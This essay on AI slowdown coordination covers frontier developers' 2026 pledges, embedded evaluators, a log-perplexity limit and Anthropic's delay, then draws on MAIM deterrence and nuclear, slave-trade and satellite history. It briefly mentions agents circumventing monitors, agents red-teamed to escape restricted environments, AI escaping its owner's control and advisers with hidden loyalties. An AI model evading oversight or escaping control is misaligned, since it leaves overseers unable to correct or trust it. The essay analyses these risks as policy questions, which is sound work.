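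Four days after that announcement, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged to set up internal controls and a board committee and to work with an outside auditor. The accord included more developers than any other agreement that year, and a company that ignored it would face some embarrassment. But it has no legal force, and an audited company can develop AI as fast as before.

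### Evaluators inside the companies

A company has little reason to trust a rival's pause if no outsider can check it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests AI models for deception and later became one of OpenAI's evaluators, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Even so, an inspector who sees only finished models can't tell whether a company has stopped training new ones.

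Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The team had six members, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. He compared them with the large resident teams that examine banks, and expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents.

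OpenAI's evaluators arrived later, after a dispute. In October, the company fired three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for communicating with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI's choice but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he finds that neither company has quite kept this promise, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

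METR now works with both of the leading companies. In principle, it could confirm to each that the other was keeping to a pause, without revealing trade secrets. This would make it a human version of the confidential AI mediator described earlier. But even a perfect check deters cheating only if a report of a violation would trigger a penalty or lead the other company to resume development.

### A proposed common limit

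On 22 November, Pachocki made the most specific proposal for a joint limit. Developers would choose a measure of how advanced a model is and promise not to exceed a certain score until they had reached an agreed milestone in monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's checks on a model's written reasoning. The promise he proposed would be conditional, unlike Anthropic's. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign that any other developer had agreed.

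Pachocki prefers log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and a recent model about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, which are standard, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37% and the newer model 47%. Pachocki expects major new capabilities to emerge at 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%.

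Different companies' scores are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide each word into many more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose one company's model divides a file into 1,000 tokens and scores 0.70 per token, for a total of 700. Another company's model that predicts the file equally well but divides it into 1,250 tokens would score 0.56. If the limit were 0.65, only the second model would appear to have crossed it. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem.

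It would be harder to stop companies from racing in ways the measure doesn't capture. As Pachocki acknowledges, teaching a model to reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its log-perplexity. A company that had reached the limit could put all its effort into such training. He therefore wants to combine several measures, although the companies would then have more to disagree about.

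OpenAI published its own scores with the proposal. Pachocki admitted that this helps competitors see where the company stands, and a disclosure that puts a company at a disadvantage is more convincing than a pledge. But it could also backfire, because in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that are strongly hostile to each other take more risks when they can see that a rival is close behind.

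### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The company had also moved more than 100 technical employees towards safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Unlike OpenAI's September pause, the delay did not follow an incident. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

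This is the year's best evidence that a leading developer will give something up without waiting for others. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to the plan, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month gap, but it is less than 3% of the slowdown that a common rule produced in Gan's example.

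Meanwhile, companies kept introducing new models. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, but has since paused general releases of new frontier models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic also went public in November, so it now has outside shareholders who may object to further delays.

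Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on more capable successors, though safety research is exempt. This adds little delay while each generation takes months, but if AI could one day train its successor almost instantly, the rule would limit a developer to about 26 generations a year. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would limit every developer to four to six generations a year.

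*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also calls for laws that require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. Amodei still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic was now asking the government to coerce both it and its rivals, which is Dixit and Olson's remedy for free-riding.

Others disagree about what such a law should do. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI too powerful for humans to control, and Casar argues for the ban in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the plan would let large companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which may improve the chances of a law, but Trump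 could veto it.

### How much AI helped

There is no public evidence that an AI system proposed, negotiated or drafted any of these agreements, or checked one company's compliance for another. The nearest case is OpenAI's preparation for ending its September pause. The company had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted environments, and engineers fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found. This made OpenAI's systems safer and probably shortened the pause, but it gave rivals no new way to check on the company.

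AI was also much of the reason for slowing down, since misbehaving agents prompted both of OpenAI's pauses. Agents that look for ways around their monitors would be poor inspectors of a rival's data centre. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep up with the potential acceleration in pretraining.

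### Beginnings of coordination, or competition as usual

An optimist can point to how much changed in ten months. In February, Anthropic gave up a promise because rivals might not match it. By late November, METR was working with both leading companies, OpenAI had published scores that helped its competitors, and Anthropic had delayed a model. A binding agreement would need inspectors and a common measure of progress, and the companies had begun to create both.

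A pessimist can reply that no company agreed to limit its pace in exchange for a rival doing the same. The companies agreed on audits, which did little to reduce their lead, and each chose the length of its own pauses. Competition may also explain some of the good behaviour. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic for a responsible practice, other companies come under pressure to adopt it. This pressure can spread practices that make a company more attractive, but it is less effective at spreading a slowdown that makes the company lose its lead.

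The pessimist explains the pace of development so far better, and the optimist makes a reasonable case on verification. Neither can tell from the companies' behaviour whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because developers would keep racing in a prisoner's dilemma, and also in a stag hunt if they doubted that the others would stop. It would be more informative if a second company accepted Pachocki's limit, or if Anthropic extended its delay in January while Google pulled ahead.

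Events in 2026 count against Davidson's expectation that leaders would want to stop once truthful advisers had warned them. Amodei, Altman and Pachocki already believed the danger was serious and said so publicly, but their companies kept releasing new models, so a warning was not enough for them. Better advice might still matter for Trump and Zuckerberg, who were less convinced that a slowdown was necessary.

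One year supports few further conclusions about advanced AI. Nobody gave AI delegates the authority to negotiate a slowdown, so whether they could do it remains untested. Withholding that authority was sensible with present systems. More capable systems might write chip-monitoring software that engineers on both sides could verify. Six evaluators reading documents cannot replace such software. But more capable systems would also make a lead of a few months more valuable, so each company would have to give up more to slow down.

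## Sudden capability jumps and what history shows about them

In 2026, the developers that talked about slowing down were only a few months apart, and none could force the others to stop. A sudden capability jump might change that in two ways. One developer or state could pull far enough ahead to impose an agreement on the rest. Or every side's advisers and inspectors could improve at about the same time, so that rivals notice a deal they had missed and find a way to enforce it. The large lead needed to impose an agreement also makes a voluntary one harder to reach, because the side in front has less to gain from it.

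### One power at the top

An imposed agreement could end in a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single highest decision-making agency. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforces a few rules and otherwise leaves people alone. Any of these could solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

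Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, partly because people have organised themselves in ever larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands to states and international bodies. The recent record is more mixed, since the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193, largely because empires broke up. Another of his reasons, which fits AI better, is that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to stop others from catching up.

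Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that being first to build very advanced AI would be enough to dominate rivals. They suggest that such AI might let its owner dominate rivals who have today's AI, but not rivals who are one step behind. Suppose country A must be 15 steps ahead of country B to dominate it, and each step takes a month. A six-month lead is then only six steps. But if A's AI takes over the research and completes a step every four days, while B still needs a month, the gap reaches 15 steps in about six weeks. Whether a six-month lead is decisive therefore depends on how fast the leader advances during it.

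The gap could also close suddenly if country B stole country A's model, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AI companies will soon be able to stop a determined state from doing so. They add that each advance may be harder than the last. AI that improves this fast is also more likely to escape its owner's control, in which case it would not give anyone in country A dominance.

Even a country with a decisive lead has to keep it long enough to use it. AI might design a weapon in days, but factories would still have to build it, and inspectors would have to reach sites all over its rival's territory.

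Better weapons would let A threaten B but wouldn't help A see what B was doing. In the earlier game between two AI developers, B gained 1 by cheating on a pause. If A can threaten B with a loss of 100, it has to catch only slightly more than 1% of violations to deter cheating. A huge threat can therefore make up for poor inspection, provided that A never attacks B when B is complying. Suppose instead that A attacks 5% of the time when B is complying and 7% of the time when B is cheating. B then averages 3 − 5 = −2 by complying and 4 − 7 = −3 by cheating. Complying is still better for B than cheating, but B would get 1 from an open race, so it will resist the arrangement if it can.

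A leader that can already dominate its rivals has little reason to accept limits on itself. In the earlier example of two states whose balance of power was about to shift, each expected 4 out of 10 from an immediate war. If the rising state could permanently guarantee its rival slightly more than 40% of the territory, the rival would have no reason to attack, and the rising state would keep almost 6. The rising state gains from the guarantee only because its rival can still attack. After the shift, when it could demand 90%, it would have no reason to offer the guarantee. A leader is therefore most likely to accept limits before the jump is complete, while its rivals can still do it serious harm.

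### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would use that opportunity to sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Under MAIM, a rival disables the project before it succeeds instead of retaliating afterward.

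Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the threat of sabotage is credible because advanced AI needs data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to put underground easily. They add that security at most AI companies is lax and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A state could start with covert cyberattacks and destroy data centres only if those failed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives precedents, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. The cyberattacks set Iran back without ending its programme, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

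Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, who argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well try. For example, if dominance is worth 10, wrecked data centres −2 and giving up 0, trying is the better choice when the chance of escaping sabotage is more than one in six. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that went ahead would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. That is plausible, but rivals who saw the protection being built might attack sooner, while they still could.

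Rivals may also misjudge each other's progress. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies who count chips and data centres could miss a better algorithm. Senior American officials said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised them in January 2025 with a strong model that needed much less computing infrastructure than American ones. A rival could also make the opposite mistake and see a bid for dominance when a country is stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service.

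Suppose a state would lose 10 units if its rival became dominant, and would lose 2 by launching an attack that prevents this. It does better to attack whenever it thinks the chance of imminent dominance is above 20%. Just above that level, the attack is almost four times as likely to hit a harmless project as a dangerous one. Arnold adds that a rival who expects such an attack has a reason to strike first.

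Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that once AI systems design their successors without human help, they might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, according to most projections, this would take months to years. *Refining MAIM*, from the AI safety institute MIRI, identifies the underlying assumption that rivals can detect dangerous progress at some stage and interrupt it in time. If they need months to do so, sabotage will deter slow bids for dominance better than sudden ones.

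Sabotage could make an agreement easier to enforce, though it doesn't produce one. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. They also think states will build inspection systems only when they have a strong reason to, and that fear of sabotage would provide one. In the pause game, sabotage is the penalty that the agreements of 2026 lacked, but that penalty would be worth accepting only if inspections were accurate.

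### What an imposed agreement costs

Today, people can leave a badly governed country, other states can overtake it, and reformers can point to somewhere better. Bostrom notes that a bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and that surveillance might make it permanent. Suppose any government has a 1% chance each year of turning tyrannical. If outside pressure ends a tyranny after 20 years on average, people will live under one about a sixth of the time in the long run. If nothing can end it, the chance that they are living under one reaches 63% after a century and keeps rising.

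Even a leader that isn't tyrannical can abuse the power to enforce an agreement. If it enforced a ban on dangerous AI research, it would also decide what counted as dangerous, and could include its competitors' most profitable products. People who had never accepted the terms would have little reason to obey when nobody was watching, so the leader would need more surveillance to enforce the same rule.

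Bostrom thinks a singleton could leave decisions to its inhabitants or their elected representatives. He also suggests that people who created one before anyone won a race could share its benefits more equally than the winner would. This seems to me the best argument for negotiating before anyone is far ahead. Once someone is, voters could remove that leader only if the leader had already given up the power to ignore them.

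### When everyone's advisers improve

Bostrom describes a second route to a singleton, which doesn't require conquest. A moral code might tell its followers to treat each other better than they treat outsiders. If enough people follow it and can tell who else does, outsiders gain by joining, until everyone has joined. Something similar might happen if all sides' AI advisers improved together.

In *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, an essay written with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, Ammann describes how people might build something similar. She imagines coalitions of people and AI systems that can establish what is true, work out what their members want, bargain easily and check that everyone keeps the deal. As a coalition invests in defence and prosperity, outsiders have less reason to attack it and more reason to join.

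Ammann admits that the rich would gain most from such bargaining, but thinks fast growth might make this acceptable. If Alice starts with twice as much as Bob and both double their wealth every year, Bob always has what Alice had a year earlier. That is reassuring if they want bigger houses, but not if a year's head start lets Alice disarm Bob.

Advisers are also unlikely to improve everywhere at once. Open models trail closed ones by several months, so the developer of a much better adviser would have it first. Its rivals couldn't tell whether the developer was using the new system to draft treaties or to design weapons, and they might respond as if it were bidding for dominance. The developer could calm them by sharing the system immediately, but only if they were confident that the system had no hidden loyalty to its developer.

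For verification to improve, better AI would have to help inspectors more than cheats. Suppose each side hides ten data centres and the other's inspectors find four, leaving six undiscovered. If a jump in capability lets each side hide twenty and the inspectors find eight, twelve remain undiscovered. Larger operations are harder to hide, which is another reason to base a deal on measurable quantities such as electricity use and chip production.

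The parties would also need enough time between jumps. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that legislation, public deliberation and institutional change can't speed up as much as AI research. If a treaty takes nine months to negotiate and ratify while AI capability doubles every four months, AI will be nearly five times as capable when the treaty takes effect as it was when talks began. Negotiators could write limits that adjust automatically, but legislators may be reluctant to approve rules whose effects they can't foresee.

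### Doubts that coordination will improve in time

Ammann expects progress to be rapid but fairly continuous, and concedes that her proposals may not help much if it isn't. A sudden jump would also be a problem for people who want to use AI to improve society's judgement, because the public would need time to adopt the tools and learn to trust them. Some reply that current models may already be good enough for the tools everybody needs. They think more advanced systems would be necessary mainly for diplomats and those who oversee AI companies, and that a few hundred people can adopt a tool quickly. A sceptic points to the internet, which in 1980 might have seemed likely to greatly improve collective decisions but has made them both better and worse.

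Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, expects AI systems to gradually get better at coordinating. He thinks this ability won't come automatically with greater intelligence and will vary between systems. He expects people to hand over control of the world to AI when it coordinates only modestly better than humans do, and still far from perfectly. He therefore thinks people don't need to solve the problem of perfectly united AIs while humans are still in charge. He adds that even powerful parties usually lose less through law and compromise than through war. If AIs gradually combined into larger blocs, he argues, people would notice the harm early and could pull back.

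Barnett's argument is meant to calm fears that AIs will suddenly form a coalition, but it also gives reason to doubt that AI will suddenly solve coordination problems. If he is right, the best AI negotiators will arrive only after people have given up control, and people will have to make the most important agreements with AI help that is only somewhat better than their own diplomats. He is less convincing about pulling back, which is also a collective action problem, because a country that limits its AI systems' ability to work together will fall behind countries that don't.

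Small improvements in ability could still produce a sudden agreement. If the penalty for cheating on the pause is 2, the developers must catch more than half of violations to deter cheating. Raising the detection rate from 20% to 45% changes nothing, but raising it further to 55% makes the pause stable. The experiment by Galiani and colleagues, in which small improvements in commitment achieved little, fits this pattern. After years of failed talks, observers might conclude that better tools don't help, even though slightly better ones would soon make an agreement possible.

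### Four years with the only bomb

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. In June 1946, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear activities and send inspectors everywhere. Members of the United Nations Security Council would not be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working.

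The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never took effect because the Soviet Union did not consent to it.

Each government had reason to fear the order of steps the other proposed. If the United States had disarmed first, it couldn't have known whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. If the Soviet Union had admitted inspectors first, it would have exposed its military weaknesses to the only nuclear power, which might then have found an excuse to keep its weapons. In Fearon's terms, the two governments had both a commitment problem and a reason to keep secrets.

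The American nuclear lead was far longer than any AI developer's today, but it was hard to use. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe. Bertrand Russell suggested threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept international control, but President Truman's government never made that threat. It also didn't know how long its lead would last. American intelligence thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in 1953, but it came in 1949. The Soviet Union didn't need to strike first because it could catch up, helped by spies who had passed on the American design.

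This case is good evidence that a powerful weapon doesn't produce an agreement without inspection and a leader willing to go first. It is weaker evidence about a jump in AI, which could improve inspection as well as weapons. AI can also speed up AI research and so widen a lead, whereas the first atomic bombs didn't help physicists build better ones. But a thief can copy a model in full, while Soviet engineers who had the American design still needed years to produce the plutonium.

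### Sixty years against the slave trade

Britain used its dominance to impose a ban on the Atlantic slave trade on other countries. At the start of the nineteenth century, its ships carried about half of the enslaved people transported across the Atlantic, and its colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar. Parliament voted to abolish the British slave trade in 1806 and 1807. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) reports that Britain expected other nations to follow quickly, but they didn't. Slave traders switched from one country's flag to another's, and between 1811 and 1850 they shipped an average of 525,000 people per decade. The Atlantic trade ended only in 1867.

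Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mostly from disease, and that it cost Britain nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years. Spending on ships, courts and diplomacy made up only 0.05% of national income. Most of the rest was business that Britain lost by holding back while its rivals did not. By 1850, Britain's share of world sugar production had fallen to 15%.

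That loss is the kind of competitive pressure the second claim describes, yet Britain persisted. Kaufmann and Pape attribute this largely to religious reformers who saw the slave trade as part of a wider corruption at home, and whose support mainstream politicians sometimes needed. A rich country can evidently bear a large competitive disadvantage for decades if enough of its voters care about the cause. But Kaufmann and Pape call Britain's campaign the most expensive moral effort of its kind in modern history, so it would be unwise to count on another.

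The patrols achieved less than the diplomacy they supported. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), summarising newer research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, reports that more than 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet was on anti-slavery patrol at the peak. The patrols freed about 150,000 people, or roughly one for every fourteen whom traders shipped between 1811 and 1850, but reduced the trade only modestly at best. The big change came when Brazil, the largest remaining market, passed its own law against the trade in 1850.

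Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the slave trade. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because Kaufmann and Pape count the coercion of Brazil and Cuba among those efforts. In 1845 Britain authorised its navy to seize Brazilian slave ships, which helped bring about Brazil's 1850 law. Britain's dominance mattered most when Britain used it to make another government enforce a ban at home.

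France and the United States distrusted even Britain's campaign against the slave trade, suspecting that Britain was searching ships to control ocean trade. In 1845, French anger forced Britain to suspend an agreement that let each navy search the other country's merchant ships. Britain had made a costly sacrifice by giving up its own slave trade decades earlier, but that didn't remove the suspicion. An AI leader that policed its rivals while continuing its own research would probably face more suspicion than Britain did.

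Britain's suppression of the Atlantic slave trade shows that one dominant power can enforce a rule abroad without governing the world. But Britain had sixty years to do it, and its sailors could board ships and find the captives. A leader in AI would find it harder to enter a data centre in a rival's territory, and copied models don't have to cross an ocean where a navy could intercept them.

This was also not an agreement that left every party better off. Slave traders and planters wanted to continue, and the people who gained most had no part in the negotiations. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, it paid the slaveowners £20 million, about 5% of its GDP, and paid the enslaved people nothing. Marginal Revolution defends the payment as the only practical and peaceful way to free them. That may be right, but the payment also shows how much a bargain can depend on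 the rights and power each side starts with, even when one side's rights are indefensible.

### Satellites on both sides

Reconnaissance satellites are the closest parallel to a capability jump that both sides share. In 1955, the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal to let each country photograph the other's territory from the air, calling it a plan for espionage. The United States recovered its first satellite photographs of Soviet territory in 1960, and the Soviet Union had its own reconnaissance satellites by 1962. Each country could then observe the other without asking permission or admitting the other's inspectors.

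Better information didn't end the arms race at once. In 1961, satellite photographs helped American analysts see that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than they had feared, but the United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By 1972, when the two countries reached an agreement, the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers of missiles, and both wanted to avoid an expensive race to build missile defences. Satellites made it possible to verify the agreement, but they were only one of several reasons for it.

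The agreements of 1972 limited things that satellites could count. Each side could have missile defences at no more than two sites, and both froze the number of their long-range missile launchers. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide anything the other side needed to see to check compliance. The Soviet Union later built a large radar where the defence treaty didn't allow one, and American satellites found it in 1983. The Soviet government admitted the violation six years later and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty stayed in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

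A convention banning biological weapons, also from 1972, had no comparable means of verification, because satellites can't tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine factory. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In the same period, it mostly kept an agreement that its rival could check.

For AI, the satellite precedent suggests that each side should be able to check compliance with instruments it built itself, rather than trust a rival's inspectors. It also suggests that better verification on both sides can help rivals who remain hostile, without making either dominant. But twelve years passed between the first photographs and the first limits, and missile silos stayed in place in the meantime. Large data centres are also big, expensive and hard to hide, whereas a copied model, like a flask of bacteria, is easier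 to hide. Even the missile limits were incomplete, because satellites couldn't count the warheads inside a missile. Both sides therefore kept within the limit on launchers and put more warheads on each missile. AI developers under a limit on computing power would likewise have reason to get more out of each chip.
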